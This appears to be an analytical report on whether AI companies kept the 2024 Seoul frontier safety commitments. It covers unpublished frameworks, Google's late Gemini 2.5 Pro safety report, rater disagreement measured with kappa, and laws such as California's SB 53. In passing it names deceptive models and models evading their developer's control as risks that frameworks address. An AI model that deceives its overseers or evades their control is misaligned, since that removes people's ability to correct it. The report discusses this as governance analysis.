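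Several sentences in the commitments are weaker than the table suggests because they use "should" instead of "will". For instance, risk assessments "should" consider outside evaluations, and thresholds "should" be defined with input from trusted actors. A company that sought no outside advice would have ignored guidance it had endorsed, which is less serious than breaking a "will" promise.

### Which companies published a framework

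The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on February 10, 2025. Three days earlier, MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to twenty. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu AI had been the only Chinese frontier company among the original sixteen.

| Position in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
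|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Had published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Researchers disagree on how many companies failed to publish. Stelling and colleagues name the six in the bottom row, while Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight of the twenty. The difference is IBM and Samsung, which Stelling and colleagues include neither among the twelve companies that published nor among the six that did not. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung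 published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Eight is the better count, because the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and IBM's summary, as METR describes it, does not meet that requirement. Whether Samsung meets it depends on what its framework covers, but METR does not list that framework among the published frontier policies. Either company could object that the commitments apply only to frontier AI, which it does not build. That would be a good defence against most of the clauses but a weak one against the duty to publish, since a company with no frontier models had no need to sign.

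Six of the original sixteen signatories had also failed to publish by December 2025, but this group includes IBM and Samsung in place of 01.AI and MiniMax. The figure "six" is therefore ambiguous without the companies' names.

Zhang and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026, but the full list behind these counts dates from December 2025. A critic should check whether any of the eight has published a framework since then. A company that has would still have missed the deadline, but it would have published late rather than not at all. The four companies that joined in February 2025 deserve more patience, because the text set no separate deadline for latecomers and three days is hardly enough time to write a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI had still not published one ten months later.

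### The Midas Project's tracker

On February 19, 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced grades for the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment in public. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

The Midas Project's tracker checked whether companies had published policies, how good those policies were and, where there was evidence, whether the companies had carried them out. The group found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited several companies with addressing the risks that experts had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

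Meta was among the ten companies reported to have fallen short, even though it had published a framework before the deadline. A report that ten companies fell short is therefore consistent with a report of fewer missing frameworks. Anyone can verify that a framework is missing, but a reader must interpret the clauses to find that a framework lacks a required component. A grade is an opinion about quality, so a company could earn a C without breaking any promise.

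xAI's case is a good test of the difference. If its placeholder-filled draft of February 2025 doesn't count as a framework, and it probably shouldn't, xAI missed the deadline by six months. This is a much simpler accusation than one based on the draft's contents.

Those contents matter for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft contained some specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests, and that xAI removed them from the final version. If the thresholds had been in force, there would have been a serious case that xAI had breached clause IV. Because they appeared only in a draft, xAI could say they were never binding, so its delay in keeping one promise made it harder to hold the company to another.

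xAI had also promised in Seoul to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Nearly two months after the launch, according to TIME, it still had not released a safety report for Grok 4. The promise has no deadline, so critics cannot name the day on which xAI broke it, but a company that never reports has not kept it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

The best-documented dispute over the Seoul text concerns Google. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying the model led industry benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported this a week later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

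The card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release, and included only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On April 28 it published a 17-page update with details of specific evaluations, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. A longer report followed in late June.

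In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google on August 29 of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK is an activist group whose volunteers had asked their representatives to sign, so the signatures are not sixty independent judgments. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

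Neither side can win the whole argument, because Google's conduct looks different under different clauses.

The late model card is the best-known part of the complaint but not the strongest, because signatories promised to "publicly report" what their models can do but did not say when. Critics could point out that this promise is on a list of current best practices, and that the best practice in 2025 was to publish a card at launch. Google could reply that its rivals were no more punctual, since OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February. "Best practice" ought to mean what the most careful developers do, which favours the critics, but they still have to infer the deadline.

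Under clause I, signatories must assess risks before deployment. Google said it had done so, and its critics did not show otherwise but objected to the lack of outside testing. Google eventually told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after releasing it. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

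Giving the institute access so late doesn't necessarily breach clause I, under which companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The clause mentions home governments, which the text defines by where a company has its headquarters, so Google's is the United States government. The lawmakers could answer that DeepMind has its headquarters in London and that the British press release listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind". Even then, "as appropriate" leaves Google considerable discretion.

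The lawmakers' best argument rests on Clause VIII, which requires signatories to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government had tested the model. The April 28 update mentioned "third-party external testers" but named none. The British institute's role became public only in late August, five months after the release.

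PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of clause I and explicitly violated clause VIII. The second conclusion is convincing on the most natural reading of clause VIII, where "if at all" implies that the public should learn whether outsiders were involved. The exception for sensitive commercial information is in clause VII, so Google could not easily use it to justify silence under clause VIII. Google's best defence is that clause VIII concerns a company's general process, which Google could describe once in its framework without reporting on each model. The wording allows that reading, under which Google would have had no duty to answer questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

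The critics might have had a stronger case under an older pledge. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn judged that this almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the Seoul text, the 2023 pledge ties each report to a particular release.

### Whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment

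On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a further reason for the missing card, saying the model was an "experimental" release. Doshi said Google first releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes a card when the production version launches. Doshi also said Google had already run the safety tests.

Throughout the Seoul text, signatories promise to take care when they "deploy" models, but the text does not define the word. One argument for Google's reading is that developers need some way to try out unfinished models. If any outside access counted as deployment, a company that let ten trusted researchers look for flaws in a model would have deployed it before they found any.

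But days before Doshi's explanation, Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The lawmakers wrote that a model anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense". They are right, because companies assess risks before deployment to catch dangers before people are exposed to them, and a malicious user can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Under Google's practice, a model that never got past the experimental stage might never get a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

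The release condition, meaning who can get the model and in what form, is therefore a better test than the label. It easily settles Google's case but not harder ones such as Larkfield's. Larkfield gives its model to forty vetted laboratories, which exposes far fewer people to the risk than Google did, but more than a company that only uses its model internally.

Showing that the release was a deployment would help the critics less than they might expect. Google would have had to assess the risks beforehand, and it said it had. The duties to report capabilities and explain the role of outsiders apply whether or not a model is deployed.

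The definition of frontier AI may exempt more models than the word "experimental" does. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Google marketed Gemini 2.5 Pro in terms that met this definition. OpenAI, however, declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and pointed out that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That defence is reasonable under the Seoul text, but it also means that a model can drop out of scope when a stronger one appears, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

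### When a signatory weakens its own framework

When a company loosens its safety policy, critics can cite the Seoul commitments as well as the policy itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. This did not breach its own policy, but Anthropic had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risks below its thresholds. That promise, in Clause IV of the commitments, has no exception for what competitors do.

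Anthropic's best defense is in the opening section of the commitments, which says that signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may "evolve in the future" as long as signatories explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this allows a company to revise anything in the eight clauses. Only three broad outcomes, such as managing risks effectively, would stay fixed. Anthropic did explain its changes, citing what Zhang and colleagues describe as collective action problems.

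On a narrower reading, companies may change their methods, such as the tests they run, but not the commitment itself. This reading seems better, because a commitment "not to develop or deploy" would mean little if a public explanation were enough to cancel it. Even so, the rewrite alone would not show that Anthropic had broken the commitment, since Anthropic would also have to go ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

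Clause IV also requires a framework to include a process for continuing only if the company judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. A critic can check this from the text alone. A policy that offers only to consider a pause, depending on what rivals do, arguably lacks such a process. Google's framework had a similar weakness in February 2025, when the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

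Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who raised a different worry about Anthropic's change. Giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without setting off an alarm. It would also be harder to accuse a company of a breach without a specific point at which it had to stop.

The duty to explain changes is easier to apply, because critics can establish that a company failed to give reasons without deciding whether the old rule was better. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's policy since the Seoul summit, and a reader can look for published reasons for each. If OpenAI left a deletion out of its change log in April 2025, as Longterm Wiki reports, it probably broke this promise, unless it explained the deletion elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without clear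 justification.

### How far Seoul supplies a common yardstick

The strongest case for using the Seoul commitments as a common standard concerns the duty to publish a safety framework. Twenty named companies accepted that duty, and observers who otherwise disagree about AI policy can see that Mistral had not published a framework by December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment argued that voluntary commitments like these could create "a floor" for agreement on how to prevent the most serious risks.

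However, the minimum standard varies because each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. Suppose Larkfield treats a model as intolerable without strong safeguards once it can coach a novice through making a dangerous virus. Norcott sets its threshold at a model that can design and release a new pandemic virus with no human help. Both publish on time, explain their choices, give examples and follow their own rules. Each then builds a model that can coach novices and has no safeguards ready. Larkfield must hold its model back while Norcott can release its own, yet both have complied with clauses II and IV.

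At the summit, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng called for thresholds to be "interoperable", so that one company's limits would also protect people from other companies' models. Signatories did not promise this, but they agreed that thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments had joined, which would matter only if those agreements contained such limits.

The last line of the Seoul commitments, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", could be used more than it has been so far. If it means that outsiders should be able to make this assessment, many frameworks fall short, because their thresholds depend on undefined words such as "severe". If only the company needs to be able to make it, almost any threshold passes. The first reading fits the text better, since one of the commitments' three outcomes is that companies be appropriately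 transparent to outsiders. But the sentence uses "should", and a company could insist on the second reading.

The Seoul commitments apply only to the companies that signed them. Axios reported that Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Mistral and xAI had signed the Seoul text, so a critic can accuse them of breaking promises as well as of having poor safety practices. DeepSeek had not, so it breaks no Seoul promise by failing to publish a framework. A critic would instead have to judge it by a separate Chinese set of commitments it signed in December 2024, under which companies pledged to test models before making them public.

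### No one to interpret the text

Governments had meant to go further. At the end of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that countries would work with companies and researchers to develop proposals on severe AI risks for discussion before the summit in France. It called this a first step towards global standards.

The mood had changed by the Paris summit in February 2025. Nolan and Kahn report that US Vice President JD Vance argued there for putting "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's agreement, which promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Signing it would not have tightened the companies' commitments.

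Neither the Paris summit nor the next one, held in New Delhi in February 2026, seems to have changed the Seoul text or appointed anyone to interpret it. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists one update since publication, which added four new signatories just before the Paris summit.

The British lawmakers therefore had to ask Google to define "deployment". They proposed that a publicly accessible model should count as deployed, but a definition adopted by Google would have bound only Google, and the company could have revised it later. Their other two requests, which depended less on interpretation, were for Google to publish a timetable for its safety reports and to name the government agencies and outside testers for each model, with the dates of their tests.

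## Checking whether independent judges reach the same verdict

Nobody outside the companies is responsible for interpreting the Seoul text, so it works as a conduct standard only to the extent that people who read it separately reach the same verdict. Most developers' own frameworks have the same weakness. Researchers can measure how often separate readers agree, and doing so takes fairly few resources.

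### Same text, same facts, separate verdicts

Several judges receive the same file on a set of alleged breaches. For each case, the file contains the version of the promise that applied and a statement of what the developer did. The judges work alone, mark each case "breach" or "no breach", and note the words they based their verdict on. They compare answers only after everyone has finished, because a judge who has seen a colleague's answer can no longer give an independent one.

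The statement of facts keeps disagreements about evidence from affecting the result. In the Larkfield dispute, it would say what the model could do and who had access to it, so the judges could differ only over what the rule meant. In another round, judges could work from the public record alone. If agreement then fell, the drop would show roughly how much disagreement missing information adds to that caused by unclear wording.

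The judges should include people who work for developers, people who criticise them, and people with no stake. Three safety campaigners might all agree on a reading of a clause that every company lawyer would reject. The cases should include some conduct that was probably allowed, because judges who see only notorious accusations may get used to answering "breach".

### Correcting for chance

Two judges who tossed coins would agree about half the time, so the raw percentage of agreement overstates how well a rule works. Measures of inter-rater agreement correct for agreement by chance. The most familiar one for two judges is Cohen's kappa.

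Suppose two judges rule on 20 alleged breaches.

| | Judge B: breach | Judge B: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: breach** | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| **Judge A: no breach** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | 11 | 9 | 20 |

They agree in 14 cases, or 70%. Each judge found a breach in 55% of the cases. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "breach" in 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%, of cases and both would say "no breach" in 0.45 × 0.45, or 20.25%. Chance alone would therefore produce 50.5% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

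kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agreed no more often than expected by chance. These two judges had a kappa of about 0.4.

The correction is larger when one verdict is rare. Suppose both judges find no breach in 16 of 20 cases and a breach in one. In the other three, Judge A alone finds a breach in two and Judge B alone in one. Raw agreement rises to 85%, but kappa falls to 0.32, because two judges who rarely find a breach will agree most of the time whatever they think of the individual cases.

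Twenty cases are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. The usual margin of error around the first result is about 0.4 either way, so the true kappa could be anywhere from close to zero to 0.8. With 200 cases in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about 0.13.

The judges' notes may be more useful than kappa. If Judge A had found a breach in all six disputed cases and Judge B in none, kappa would be 0.44, almost the same as before. But Judge A would clearly be the stricter reader, and the notes might show that the difference comes from a single word that a drafter could fix.

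High agreement does not prove that the judges are right. Before 2026, a panel that read only the main text of Anthropic's policy, and not the footnote that qualified the pledge to pause, might have agreed unanimously that the pledge was unconditional.

### Why raters disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta

Several groups score AI developers on safety, and they do not always agree. In its study of twelve safety frameworks, SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. In July 2025, the scorecard website AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind 21% (SaferAI quotes this as 20%) and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta in its latest index, which grades safety frameworks separately from the other areas it covers.

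| Rater and date | What it judged | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Safety practices in seven areas | 21% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | C+ | D+ |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | C | C- |
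| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | All six areas of its index | C | D+ |

The raters use different scales, so a 20% from one cannot be compared with a C from another. Readers can still compare how each rater orders the two companies and roughly how far apart it places them.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch seem to differ mostly because they assessed different material. SaferAI read only the companies' frameworks, not their model cards or published research. AI Lab Watch scored what companies do as well as what they plan. Two of its categories, risk assessment and support for safety research, account for more than 11 of the 16 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. Its category weights have almost no effect. If all seven categories counted equally, Google DeepMind would score about 20% and Meta about 4%.

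SaferAI gives similar reasons for its own result. It credits Meta with more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, and marks Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both scorecards could be right, since a company can test its models thoroughly and still promise very little.

Scope does not so easily explain why SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute disagree about safety frameworks. For that part of its index, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. In December 2025 they placed Google DeepMind a full letter grade above Meta, while SaferAI rated the two about the same. This looks like a difference of judgement, but it may partly reflect weighting, since the institute's reviewers choose their own weights, or the two groups may have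 read different versions of a framework. By July 2026 the institute's gap between the two companies had narrowed to a third of a grade. SaferAI also updated its ratings that month, so its scores of 21% and 20% for the two companies may be out of date.

SaferAI's one-point gap is weak evidence for ranking one company above the other. The middle of its scale moves in 25-point steps, from 25% to 50% to 75%. If its 65 criteria counted equally, moving three of them by one such step would shift a company's total by more than a point, enough to reverse the order.

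When the raters do agree, their agreement is weaker confirmation than their number suggests. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute have all ranked Anthropic first, but the institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research and material from SaferAI, so an error in either source could affect more than one rating.

### Why published scores hide disagreement

Kappa requires at least two sets of verdicts that people reached separately, and most raters never publish them. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four parts of each framework and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until disagreement was small. This is a sensible way to produce consistent scores, but it doesn't show how far the researchers would have differed on their own, because each criterion had only one initial scorer and the reviewers started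 from that person's answer. Since SaferAI published its reasoning and the passages it relied on, someone else could give the passages to new judges without the scores and measure how far their verdicts differ.

The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so an average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping their grading consistent.

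AI Lab Watch is mainly one person's work. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and described the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked him to drop the percentages, others defended them as a guide to where companies differ. That is a reasonable use, but it does not require anyone else to arrive at the same figures.

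An older exercise, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (October 2023), came closer to the right design. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with 42 practices that the British government had just recommended. Fifteen people took part, and at least two of them independently assigned and checked each score. Google DeepMind got 75% and Meta 48%. The group released its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores, but its write-up doesn't include how often the scorers agreed.

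All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too broad or vague. Judges will agree about a clause that nobody can fail, but their agreement does not help catch a breach. Kappa is undefined for such a clause because chance agreement is 100%.

### How sustainability ratings diverge

Investors have faced a similar problem for much longer. Rating agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and funds use the scores to choose investments. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. By contrast, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

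They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, and got 0.55. By the usual guideline, 0.8 is desirable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. The two judges in the example above would score about 0.41, well below both.

To find out why the agencies differed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and separated three causes of divergence. Agencies differ in scope when one covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They differ in measurement when they assess the same subject differently, for example when one judges a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. They differ in weighting when they disagree about how much each subject should count. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weighting for 6%.

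The exact shares depend on how broadly the categories are drawn. If only identical indicators had been treated as the same subject, all of the divergence would have counted as scope. But a second set of categories, from an accounting standards body, gave consistent results.

These percentages do not apply directly to AI, and nobody has done the same calculation for the raters above. But the percentages suggest that judges would disagree a lot even if they shared a list of topics. For example, two judges can agree that a developer must test whether its model can help with biological weapons, but disagree on whether a written quiz counts as a test.

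Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. On a panel, a judge who already thinks xAI is reckless may read an ambiguous clause against it, and one who admires Anthropic may be quicker to notice a footnote in its favor. A panel could check for this by giving some judges the same case with a different company's name on it.

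Credit ratings agree with one another more than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues attribute this partly to the clear meaning of creditworthiness, the probability that a borrower will default, and partly to a century of convergence in financial reporting. ESG performance has no such definition, and firms have wide discretion over what they disclose. Developers' safety promises currently resemble ESG more than credit in both respects, but a promise to run a test need not have either problem.

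Disagreement among raters also sends companies conflicting signals about what the market values, so they have less reason to improve, and investors are less likely to reward them if they do. A Maghribi agent is in the same position when half the merchants think he cheated and half do not.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because they think it would lock in an imperfect measure, invite firms to manipulate it and discourage better ones. They also find that the ratings contain real information despite the noise. Their objection also applies to ratings of AI safety, since nobody yet knows the best way to measure it. It applies much less to judging whether a developer broke a pledge, because judges need to work out what the developer promised, and the developer has already chosen the words.

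### A low rating is not a finding of breach

As with the Midas Project's grades, a low score for quality does not show that a company broke a promise. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for whether companies adhered to the Seoul commitments, but it is one of ten in the grade for information sharing, and readers cannot tell from that grade which clause, if any, a company broke.

So raters who disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta might still easily agree on whether either company had broken a particular promise. Identical ratings would not show that raters could agree on a breach, either.

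### The White House commitments, scored twice

None of these ratings directly tests whether judges agree about breaches. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It covers eight commitments, which companies made mostly in 2023, and turns them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. The researchers checked each of the 16 signatories against each indicator, 480 pairs in all, looking for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that the company had done what the wording required.

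OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%. The average across the sixteen companies was 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, each supplying a source and a quotation, and the whole team discussed the pairs on which they differed. Before the discussion, the two agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, though they do not correct for chance. If each scorer said "yes" about as often as in the final scores (53%), chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa would be roughly 0.5. That is higher than the kappa for the two judges in the example but below the usual guideline for drawing conclusions.

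Judges who had not worked together might agree less often than the two scorers, who belonged to one small team that sharpened its criteria as disagreements came up. On the other hand, each scorer had to interpret the evidence as well as the commitment, and companies' documents varied greatly in detail. Judges given an agreed statement of facts would have had less to disagree about.

The 117 initial disagreements average about seven per company. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and fourth-place Microsoft satisfied 22, so a different pair of scorers might well have ranked the top four in another order. It is very unlikely that they would have placed Apple, which satisfied four, near the top.

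Wang and colleagues say a core source of disagreement was ambiguous wording, along with the question of how each commitment applied to each company. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta got the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. The researchers credited constructive steps and did not subtract for contradictory ones, but another judge could reasonably have withheld the point because of the encryption.

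Scoring was inconsistent when a commitment barely applied to a company. Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. But some companies that largely do not develop models scored zero for protecting model weights. Judges of alleged breaches need a third answer, "does not apply", or they will record some companies as keeping promises that never affected them and others as breaking such promises.

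A zero in this study also doesn't show a breach, only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence of compliance. The companies hadn't promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero for that commitment. The first seven signatories had also limited their commitments to models more powerful than any released at the time, but the study scored each company's flagship model, which may not have been that powerful.

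Companies also assessed their own compliance. Meta counted published material about its models as fulfilling the commitment to share information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems, and was not awarded the point. In both cases, the company and the scorers could have agreed on the facts and still disagreed about what the commitment required.

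The researchers released all 480 final scores with their reasons and references, so a proper test could build on them. Someone could remove the scores, replace the references with a short agreed statement of facts, check that each promise covered the model in question, and give the files to people from Meta and Salesforce and to the companies' critics.

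## Using laws and official codes as a common standard

The two researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed partly because companies had made broad promises, such as "protecting children". A legislature can replace such wording with a definition that binds every developer, or it can let developers write their own rules and require each one to follow them. Most laws and official codes on frontier AI do some of each, so whether a breach is defined the same way for all developers varies by clause.

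When a law requires developers to report an accident within 15 days, an observer needs only two dates to tell whether a report was late. But if the law only requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, the observer still has to read those frameworks to tell whether they complied.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Same for every developer it covers | Left to each developer |
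|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Definitions of catastrophic risk, deployment and critical safety incident; a report at launch; incident reports within 15 days | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Most of the safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Incident reports; a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Most of the safety framework |
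| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Duties to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | How to do these things |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | Four risks to assess; incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Risk tiers and the level of acceptable risk |
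| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | An internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31 | Unclear until minimum standards appear, due by January 31, 2027 |
| Paris Call | Voluntary, signed in November 2026 | A promise to share alerts about serious incidents | When outside testing is "appropriate" |

### California's shared definitions

AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) includes several definitions that would have shortened the disputes over the Seoul text. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

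SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could hardly have claimed that its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was mainly for evaluation, since any free user could try it. The law also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than launch, so Google's late safety report for that model would very probably have been a violation had the law been in force. Larkfield's case is harder to judge. The company has deployed its model if the forty laboratories are using it for their own research, but not if they are testing it for Larkfield.

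The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

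This definition specifies which risks a framework must address, but companies still set their own thresholds for how much risk is too much, as they do under the Seoul commitments. Larkfield may therefore have to hold back a model while Norcott, which wrote a laxer threshold, lawfully releases an equally dangerous one.

The legislature meant SB 53 to let large AI developers set their own safety standards. Their frameworks must address ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain their own approach. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of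 up to $1 million per violation.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make them about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework itself. OpenAI could therefore lose the argument over its "ambiguous" clause on GPT-5.3-Codex and owe a penalty for breaking its framework, even if its statement that it had complied was lawful.

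Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. The 15-day reporting deadline is the same for everyone, but a customer cannot check whether a particular company met it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and Nolan reported in February that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

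### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a first violation there can cost up to $1 million. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much stricter than California's, so a developer that reports an incident on the fifth day could meet California's deadline but miss New York's.

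Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can look at internal records that customers never see. But if auditors check Larkfield and Norcott each against its own framework, clean audits would not mean that the two companies had met the same standard. Two auditors could also interpret the same vague phrase differently, as the raters of safety frameworks do.

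The EU AI Act sets stricter common requirements than California's law. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider that follows its own framework perfectly can therefore still breach the Act if the framework is weak, whereas it would not breach California's law as long as the framework covered the ten required topics.

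The Act, however, defines systemic risk more loosely, in terms of significant effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no figure for deaths or damage. It also covers more models, because it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally have duties under the Act but none under SB 53.

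Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess the same four risks that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers. They must define measurable risk tiers, which is more than SB 53 requires, but they choose the tiers themselves. Signing is optional, and Meta declined. A provider that doesn't sign must convince the European Commission that it complies in some other way.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

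President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

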